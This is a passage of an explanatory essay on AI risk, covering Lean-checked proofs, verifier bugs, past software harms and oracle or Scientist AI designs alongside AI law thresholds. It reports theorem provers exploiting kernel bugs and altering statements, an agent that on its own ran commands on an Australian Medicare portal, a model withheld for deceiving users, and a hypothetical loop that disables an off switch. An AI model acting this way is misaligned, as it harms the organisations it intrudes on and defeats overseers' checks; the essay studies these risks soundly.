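for every complex number $s$. The proof took months of repeated work in which Alpöge guided the model, according to press accounts collected by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. It came as 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One number theorist said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

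A general model adds that breadth. AlphaProof looks for the next step in a formal proof, while a system like Claude can also use ideas from published work, take advice from a mathematician in ordinary language, and drop an approach that isn't working. Minsky's imagined machine would have turned the planet into computers to prove this same hypothesis. The proof didn't require that much computing power or a system with that single goal. But it did involve a general model, and a system that can make progress in so many ways may also have many ways to do something its user didn't want.

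### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean treats a proof as an object that a small program called the kernel can inspect. For example, a proof of "if $P$, then $Q$" acts as a function that turns any proof of $P$ into a proof of $Q$. If $g$ is such a function and $p$ is a proof of $P$, the kernel accepts $g(p)$ as a proof of $Q$. If $r$ proves some other claim, the kernel rejects $g(r)$. A long proof consists of an enormous number of steps about as simple as this one. The kernel checks them all, so it doesn't matter whether a person, AlphaProof or Claude wrote them.

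If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof of a formal statement $S$, then

$$\mathcal{A} \vdash S$$

which means that $S$ follows from the axioms $\mathcal{A}$. This is a very strong guarantee, but it is a guarantee about $S$ and $\mathcal{A}$, and both need checking.

Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, so a file can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which fills a gap in an unfinished proof. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems in Alpöge's release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

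The formal statement is harder to check, because it has to mean what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement looks right, and Lean accepts it as properly formed. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake does no harm, since nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse, because Lean will then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

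Such mistakes are common in the problem sets that researchers use to compare provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five popular sets and their variants, about 10,000 problems. They found 4,833 possible defects, including 398 that a computer could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples. Many of the variants overlap, so these figures aren't error rates. Some defects come from Lean's conventions, under which $2 - 3 = 0$ for natural numbers and $2/0 = 0$. Others come from contradictory conditions, which let a prover derive anything. After correcting the statements, the researchers found that some scores had been too high and others too low.

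How much a person has to read to check a formal statement varies a lot. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines on top of definitions that experts had already examined, while the Hodge conjecture currently needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and checking its statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He also looked at 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

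A correct formal proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in the written version. An AI that translates a flawed proof into Lean can replace the flawed step with a valid one. The theorem is then proved, but not by the written argument. The article also shows that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a universal translator, but experts can still check a particular statement of a few lines.

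### When the checker is wrong

Everything above assumes that the kernel has no errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a programming error that let the kernel accept a false statement. The developers fixed the error an hour after it was reported.

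The proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in another language. Nanoda had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But that calculation applies only to proofs that go wrong by accident. A system that searches for something both checkers will accept can find the rare case, just as a solver finds the chemicals that its model overrates. Kumar believed the proof exploited both bugs by coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

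Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision. It comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche could still undermine it, so there is also a version called con-ron, written in a different programming language.

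All of this was in place when the Riemann proof appeared. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files, two programs had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, had accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and got no errors. The hypothesis is proved, and the remaining work is to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen intermediate claims.

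Other provers have also received credit for invalid proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, benefited from a bug that made Lean report success for proofs the kernel had never properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute at least three of its claimed solutions to this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit that recompiled every apparently successful proof and listed what it depended on. The audit removed four solutions at one search budget and eight at another. On several other problem sets, the model sometimes produced the same suspicious pattern, but no false proof was accepted.

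Another prover used similar tricks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) lists proofs that altered the theorem they were supposed to prove, or that relied on axioms the model had made up. To guard against this, the team compared the structure of each finished proof with that of the original statement and rejected any proof that had changed the statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, is less worried about general agents. *Riemann con leche* reports that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only "publicity stunts" made to look like unprompted attempts. These views can be reconciled because they concern different behaviors. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote huge numbers of proofs and learned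 from the ones that scored, so it could come to rely on a bug without representing it as a bug, as Feldt's search did with the aircraft brake. Breitner was discussing an agent that decides to look for a flaw in the kernel because a legitimate proof is too much work. The chess experiment suggests that agents can do something like this when they have no hope of succeeding legitimately, but nobody seems to have documented it in Lean.

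### What happens while the search is going on

A Lean file is also a program, and compiling it can run code its author put there. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because such code could in theory delete all his files. The groups that certified the Riemann proof avoided this danger at the final stage by exporting the proof as plain data, which the checkers could read without running any of the original code.

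These precautions protect the verdict and the computer that produces it, but they don't record what the agent did beforehand. Suppose two agents submit identical proofs, but one worked only in its own folder while the other borrowed a colleague's password to get more computing time. The checker will correctly accept both proofs, because both are valid. To find out about the password, someone has to look at the agent's commands and the records of the computers it used.

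## Which harms come from which kind of system

An agent that borrows a colleague's password to finish a proof has itself chosen the harmful step. Most of the harm software has done so far came from programs without goals, some of which can only print an answer, and it involved no such choice.

### Reversing the score

The simplest route to harm is a person asking a solver for something harmful. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, did this as a warning, using a program that designs drug molecules. Its objective function normally penalizes predicted toxicity. When the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity, the program listed thousands of toxic candidates within hours, including known chemical weapons.

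In $f(x) = h(g(x))$, they had changed only $h$. The model $g$ predicts how poisonous a molecule is equally well whether $h$ rewards or penalises poison. A developer can't just remove $g$, because a drug designer needs it to avoid poisons. Researchers call such abilities "dual-use", a term that Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) apply to biology in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

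The experiment produced only a list of molecules, and nobody made any of them. A search for poisons, like a search for drugs, will pick out some candidates that its model rates too highly. Turning the list into a weapon would also take skill, equipment and ingredients, many of which the law controls.

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and this is one of the main checkpoints in biology. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed the DNA for them. This was also a computer study, and the researchers made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they worked with the makers of the screening software on a fix. The updated programs caught far more of the rewritten proteins, though not all, and the researchers limited access to their most sensitive data to people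 who pass a vetting process. A US executive order of May 2025 had already directed officials to revise the federal rules on screening, but screening was still voluntary in most countries when the study came out.

A language model can often recognise what a request is for and refuse it, and since 2025 leading companies have added filters aimed specifically at help with biological and chemical weapons. People do find ways around both safeguards. A molecule-design program can't refuse a request because it represents only molecules and scores, not what the molecules are for. The checks have to come from the people who control access to the program and the firms that sell DNA and chemicals.

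### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, though nobody had intended harm. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth. On that server, the signal meant to start the new code started an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

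The old function sent out small orders until they added up to the customer's large one. But in 2005 programmers had moved the part that kept count, so the function no longer stopped when the large order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The router's actions changed the market, but its feedback loop was broken, so it no longer received the information that should have stopped it. Its goal was ordinary, and the program wasn't particularly clever.

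People were present throughout, but they were too slow and knew too little. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before trading opened, but staff didn't normally read these messages as alerts. When they tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started on those as well. At roughly $10 million a minute, even an excellent ten-minute response would have cost about $100 million. An automatic limit on the firm's total losses could have stopped the trading sooner, without anyone having to work out what had gone wrong.

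### When everyone follows good advice

Advice can do harm even when every answer is correct. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow bridge and continues on a wide road, while the southern one starts with a wide road and ends with a narrow bridge. A wide road takes 22 minutes however busy it is, and a bridge takes $n/50$ minutes when $n$ drivers use it. If half the drivers take each route, everyone needs

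$$\frac{500}{50} + 22 = 32 \text{ minutes}$$

A navigation app then finds a back street, one minute long, from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges and arrives in $10 + 1 + 10 = 21$ minutes, so the app is right to recommend it. It is right about the second driver too. Once all 1,000 follow the advice, the journey takes

$$\frac{1000}{50} + 1 + \frac{1000}{50} = 41 \text{ minutes}$$

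Every driver now loses nine minutes a day, and no driver can get the time back by changing routes alone, because going back to either old route would take $20 + 22 = 42$ minutes. This effect is called Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968.

Better data wouldn't help, because the objective function $T(r)$ covers one traveller's time and leaves out the delay that traveller causes others. Even with perfect knowledge of the traffic, the app would still recommend the back street, since 41 is less than 42. A company could instead minimise everybody's total time by sending only 50 drivers by the back street and splitting the rest evenly between the two old routes. But it would then have to withhold a 22-minute route from the 950 people it sends on 32.5-minute routes, and a rival app could win those customers by showing them the faster one.

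The numbers are invented, and real traffic is messier. But whatever the numbers, people who live on the back street have reason to complain, because drivers' travel times don't include the residents' loss of peace and quiet. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey town near a busy bridge into New York, closed about 60 streets to most outside drivers at rush hour because apps were sending so many cars through.

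A route planner only suggests routes, and any driver can ignore them. But when thousands of people follow them without thinking, the result is much the same as if the planner steered the cars.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In all these cases, the harmful step came from a person's request, an error or the combined effect of many users. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent took a harmful step that no one had asked for and that wasn't a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

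OpenAI's research team had given the agent a dull task, internet research on public spending on medicines (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. (The prime minister gave the date as June 18, which it still was in the United States.) The portal held totals for things like health spending and drug subsidies, which Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian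 Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) describes as popular with researchers.

The agent discovered that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI told the agency this in a September email, and added that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, deleted data, or set up a way to return.

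A search engine given the same question would have returned public pages. A security scanner, a narrow system that acts, might have found the same weakness, but only after somebody had directed it to scan the portal. The agent chose both the target and the method itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it was looking for.

The incident is more simply explained as an agent looking for data and going around an obstacle than as a small case of resource-seeking. Access to a server is useful for many goals, but a system gathering power for later would have had good reason to keep that access and collect passwords, and OpenAI's review found no sign of either.

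Officials and journalists disagree about how serious the breach was. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister at the time, called its impact "relatively minor" and said that the system had not been compromised in any way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The first statement seems fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which an outsider ran commands on the server and wrote a file to it. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, whereas Albanese called its contents non-sensitive (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

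They also report that OpenAI considered the agent's visit to the Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to disclose under its own criteria, because the visit "seemed consistent with public access". The timeline says the agent tried to get non-public data, but both accounts can be true because the attempt failed. How serious the visit seems depends heavily on whether one counts the failed attempt or only the data the agent obtained.

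Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that in October the government was still considering whether anyone had broken the law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that month that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that agents could be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here". "Accidental" is a reasonable description of what OpenAI's staff did, but it fits the agent less well, since the agent tried one technique after another until something worked. We can't tell from a list of its actions whether it recognised that it had no permission.

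OpenAI's response was slow. Knight's staff could see their losses within minutes, whereas OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, almost two months after it happened, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had wanted more facts first. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

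The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the hack the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations.

The Medicare breach caused a trivial financial loss compared with Knight's. The more worrying difference is that nobody could have listed beforehand everything the agent was able to do, because it had a general model and an internet connection. Knight's engineers could have written such a list for their router, which could only send orders. For the agent, engineers could only restrict the connection, and OpenAI has since done this by giving agents in these research environments stored copies of web pages instead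 of live access.

### Concerns by kind of system

In this table, "narrow acting systems" are programs such as Knight's router or a self-driving car, and "systemic effects" are harms that arise when many people or programs use similar systems at once.

| Concern | Solvers | Narrow acting systems | Chat models | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes: a user can supply a harmful objective, and the solver can't recognise it | Yes, within one field: a trader can use a program to manipulate prices | Yes: a user can ask for harmful advice, though the model may refuse | Yes, and more broadly: the agent can carry out a harmful plan as well as write it |
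| Error | Yes, but the harm waits until somebody uses the answer | Yes, and often before anyone can step in | Yes: a false answer can sound convincing to the person who acts on it | Yes: a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones |
| Specification gaming | Yes, within the permitted answers: the search exploits flaws in the model or score | Yes, with real effects: a recommender can raise clicks by promoting outrage | Yes, through text: training on people's approval can reward flattery | Yes, with the most options: the agent may be able to change the scoring itself |
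| Systemic effects | Yes: thousands of people can follow the same route | Yes: trading programs can react to one another's sales and deepen a crash | Yes: millions of readers can receive the same mistaken advice | Probably: many copies of one model can make the same bad choice at once |
| Deception | Rarely: most solvers don't represent a reader, though one that searches over messages can find a misleading one | Only in special cases: a poker program bluffs within the game | Yes: the model can predict what a reader will believe | Yes: the agent can also hide its actions or alter records |
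| Loss of control | Not alone: the program stops after answering and has no way to resist | Briefly: people may be too slow to stop it, but it doesn't plan to evade them | Unlikely alone: it acts only through its readers | Possible: it can represent its overseers and act against them, though experts dispute how likely this is |

Few cells in the table are marked "no". The first four concerns apply to every kind of system, so someone who worries only about agents will miss most of what the table covers. Only deception and loss of control depend heavily on what a system can represent. There is already commercial evidence of deception. Smalley and Greig report that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it tended to deceive users deliberately.

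Some critics would object that any table with a row for loss of control diverts attention from harms that people are already suffering. The "Robodebt" scheme, which the department that later became Services Australia began in 2016, is a strong example for them. It automatically compared people's benefit claims with their yearly income, spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, was treated as earning $1,000 every fortnight, even after their income had fallen to zero. The scheme therefore calculated a debt that didn't exist. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. This ordinary error in a narrow system did far more damage than the agent that broke into Services Australia's statistics portal in 2026.

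The critics are right that the table can't convey this. It gives Robodebt part of one cell and gives as much space to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It is less clear that worrying about one kind of harm makes people neglect the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which participants who read about AI catastrophes became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. But the critics mostly have in mind how a government divides its budget or a parliament its time, which survey answers don't show.

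The bottom row of the table rules out only loss of control for solvers, which answers the opposite objection, that the table makes narrow systems look safe. A chemical or biological attack planned with a solver's help could kill a great many people even if the solver did exactly what its user asked.

A general agent can also increase the risk from a formal solver. The molecule designer's user once had to know how to install the program, set up its objective and interpret the results. A general agent can do much of that work for someone who doesn't know how, so more people would be able to misuse the solver even if it were no more capable than before.

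## Designs and laws that depend on the distinction

If loss of control comes mainly from agents, one way to avoid it is to build very capable systems that are not agents. The oldest proposal of this kind is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. But as Yudkowsky's example of the despairing patient showed, an answer can do harm just because somebody reads it. Designers have therefore tried to restrict the answers, or to change the training so that the system has no incentive to choose an answer for its effects.

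### An oracle that only proves theorems

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky reaches the most restricted design through a dialogue. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to cheat. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth. Bob worries that it could do something clever with the radio waves or manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and asks only which of two policies is better. Bob replies that nobody can check the choice, so a hostile AI could pick the policy that leads to a future it prefers.

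In Alice's final version, people choose a statement in advance and write it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. The AI looks for a proof and passes it to a proof checker, which outputs a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this design might work.

Nothing in the design stops the AI from forming goals. The design is supposed to be safe even if the AI is hostile, because the AI can't produce a 1 without a valid proof. It can mislead people only by withholding a proof. A 1 is therefore trustworthy, but people can learn very little from a 0, because the statement might be false, unprovable or too hard for the AI, or the AI might have withheld a proof.

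The guarantee depends on the checker, and a hostile AI would look for a false proof like the Collatz one, which fooled two checkers. Bob complains instead that the oracle is useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how the answer would save the world. He guesses that the oracle would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades but his own group's work on AI theory by only a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them.

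Engineers can state some properties of software and microchips as theorems, for example that a program never reads memory belonging to another program. A trustworthy output of 1, confirming that such a theorem has been proved, would be very useful to them. But someone must first write the program and the statement to be proved, and whether a drug is safe or a bank will fail cannot be stated as a theorem of set theory.

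People would also be tempted to let more information out. A mathematician who learned only that the Riemann hypothesis was provable would want to see the proof, and a proof as long as Alpöge's would give a hostile author a lot of room to hide something harmful. Alice's suggestion to let the AI propose theorems about AI design runs into the same problem. Bob fears that the AI would slip in a trick that let it take over later.

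### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI can take almost any factual question. Its designers try to prevent goals from forming, rather than contain a system that may already have them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* bases the design on three "pillars of agency": intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the range of things a system can do). The paper argues that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way agents are. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent but have no goals and only output probabilities.

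A query consists of some context $x$ and a statement $y$, and the output is an estimate of the probability that $y$ is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the part that makes these estimates the Predictor. It is trying to approximate

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ gives the probabilities before seeing any data, and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ observations.

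Before training, software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. An advertisement that says a drug works becomes the statement "this company said that the drug works", which is true whether or not the drug does anything. The training then treats "the drug works" as a separate, hidden statement that might help to explain why people said what they said. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 30% probability that the drug works. If companies advertise useless drugs just as readily as good ones, the advertisement leaves this at 30%. A positive report from a trial that detects a working drug 80% of the time, and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time, raises it to

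$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 87\%$$

An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would, and Bengio and colleagues think it can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, in the process. The Predictor is meant to treat a person's expression of such a drive as something to explain. It can answer directly or average over possible explanations that another component, the Explainer, proposes in plain language that people can read.

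The main protection against a Predictor acquiring goals is a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, under which developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this week, but if a trusted forecaster announces that it will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. A forecast of survival will be right 90% of the time, and a forecast of failure 99% of the time. Developers who wanted only accuracy, and rewarded forecasts for coming true, would therefore teach the system to cause bank failures.

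Scientist AI avoids this by training on fixed data. The Predictor can still estimate what an announcement would do to the bank, but that effect never feeds back into the current training run. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to release. The rule even forbids developers from choosing between two versions by how well each performed after release. A company might find that hard to obey, since keeping the version customers like would break the rule by letting the answers' effects on customers influence the choice.

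A guardrail then checks each answer before anyone sees it. The Predictor estimates the probability of a certain harm if the answer is released, $p_1$, and if it is withheld, $p_0$. The system withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 2%, the left side is about 3.0, so a threshold of 2 would block it.

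### What the safety case proves

Even with honest training, the process might happen to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how badly they score in training. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups under random starting conditions, and let $C$ be a limit on how much training can multiply that share. They prove that, at every step of training,

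$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The controversial claim is that $R$ and $C$ are really small, not the inequality itself. Bengio and colleagues argue for this claim but do not measure either quantity. They argue that $R$ is small because a serious harm would need many false reports of safety that all fit together. If a plan needed 20 such errors, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-40}$. But errors in a neural network need not be independent. A single faulty concept could produce all 20, and then multiplying the probabilities would not give the chance of all 20 occurring.

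They answer that a coordinated pattern of errors would worsen the training score, and that nothing in training rewards the coordination. This makes the outcome less likely, but how much less is an empirical question. They also admit that the Predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words, which would not appear in its explanations.

The case is also limited because it treats the correct probabilities given the data as the standard, so even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. Nor does the case cover one-off mistakes or misuse. One advantage is that more computing power should make the system safer, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, because it brings the answers closer to a single correct value and leaves less room to choose among them.

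LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, released the safety case in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The paper specifies what the software for separating facts from claims must do, but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other companies' AI.

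LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and then asked it which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) could easily tell, often without a mistake. One of the disturbances is a technique that developers have used in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could notice that it is being trained. A deceptive model that noticed this could behave well only during training.

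### Putting the Predictor in a loop

The obvious objection is that users will turn Scientist AI into an agent. They wouldn't need to retrain it. For each possible action $a$, a short program could ask the Predictor how likely a goal $G$ is if somebody does $a$, and then carry out

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, Q(G \mid \text{do}(a))$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. After each action, the program would add what happened to the context and ask again. The Predictor would have no goal, but the arrangement as a whole would. Given Russell's coffee errand, the program would disable the off switch, because the Predictor would honestly report that this raised the chance of success.

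*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio's group, describes such a loop and proposes the guardrail, security measures and laws as defences. However, anyone with a copy of the Predictor could remove the guardrail.

LawZero itself is now researching "agentic extensions". This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an agent whose goal is written in readable code, and which relies on an honest predictor to report the harm each plan would do, should be easier to check than an agent whose goal is somewhere in its neural network. But the 2026 safety case covers only the Predictor, so LawZero would need a new one for the agent.

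### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a rule about which systems developers may build, rather than a particular design. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where autonomy means acting without much oversight and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. His rule would let developers build systems with one or two of these at a high level, but not all three.

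The rule allows a self-driving car, which isn't general, and a chat model or Scientist AI, which isn't autonomous. Inputs and outputs vary by system, and the rule doesn't stop a system from forming goals. It protects people because a system with a bad goal would lack either the generality, the skill or the autonomy to do much to pursue it.

Part of the reasoning is that narrow systems are more predictable. A chess program may play moves no one could have foreseen, but it will only play chess. Aguirre argues that even the kinds of things a general model will do are hard to predict. Limiting generality therefore rules out many surprises in advance, whereas a general model needs someone to monitor it.

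Aguirre wants governments to enforce the rule partly through strict liability. Developers who combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm their systems cause, even if nobody can show they were careless. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this liability. Governments would also cap the computing power developers use to train and run AI.

Developers can't really leave autonomy out as if it were a separate part, because it depends on how reliable the model is. Aguirre points out that a task with 20 steps needs each step to go right 97% of the time to succeed about half the time. At 99.9% per step, the same task succeeds 98% of the time. A general model that needs constant supervision this year could therefore work alone next year just because it makes fewer mistakes, and a user would only have to run it in a loop. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only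 humans combined all three properties at a high level. That is much less true now, given the agents companies sell.

Several permitted systems could also be combined into a forbidden one, as bounded services can in Drexler's model. A regulator would have to assess the combination, which may exist only on a customer's computer.

### Where the law draws its line

Lawmakers also treat narrow systems differently, but mostly without considering whether a system is an agent. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how a company sells it. Goals and actions are not part of the definition.

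Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

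A common estimate of training compute is

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of pieces of data, such as short fragments of words. A model with a billion parameters reaches the line after about 17 trillion pieces. This is small by current standards. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's eight reference models had between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters and took from $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

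The test is only a guide, and a model's actual range of tasks can override the result either way. The Commission's examples of narrow models include several trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold. One plays chess or video games, and another models the weather. Both fail the test because neither generates language or images from text. A model that transcribes speech passes because it generates text, but the Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it can do well. The same goes for a model that only writes songs. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

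The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk. The Act lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the factors to consider, but only for models that are already general-purpose.

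California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP is a "frontier model". The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered any AI model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, whether or not the model was general. It also covered smaller models that developers had trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to California's, including its revenue test.

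The calls in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence also spared narrow AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October of that year, asks for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement welcomes AI tools and objects to systems that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A superhuman chess engine is therefore fine. But an oracle with that range of ability would fall under the ban even if it never acted. Bengio signed the statement, although a sufficiently advanced Scientist AI might meet its definition. (The ban would end once its safety was widely accepted, so the two positions are compatible.)

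| Rule | Must the model be general? | Training compute | Money | Role of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Yes | Over $10^{23}$ FLOP, as a guide | None | None |
| EU, systemic risk | Yes | Over $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation | None | One factor in designation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Appears among the harms |
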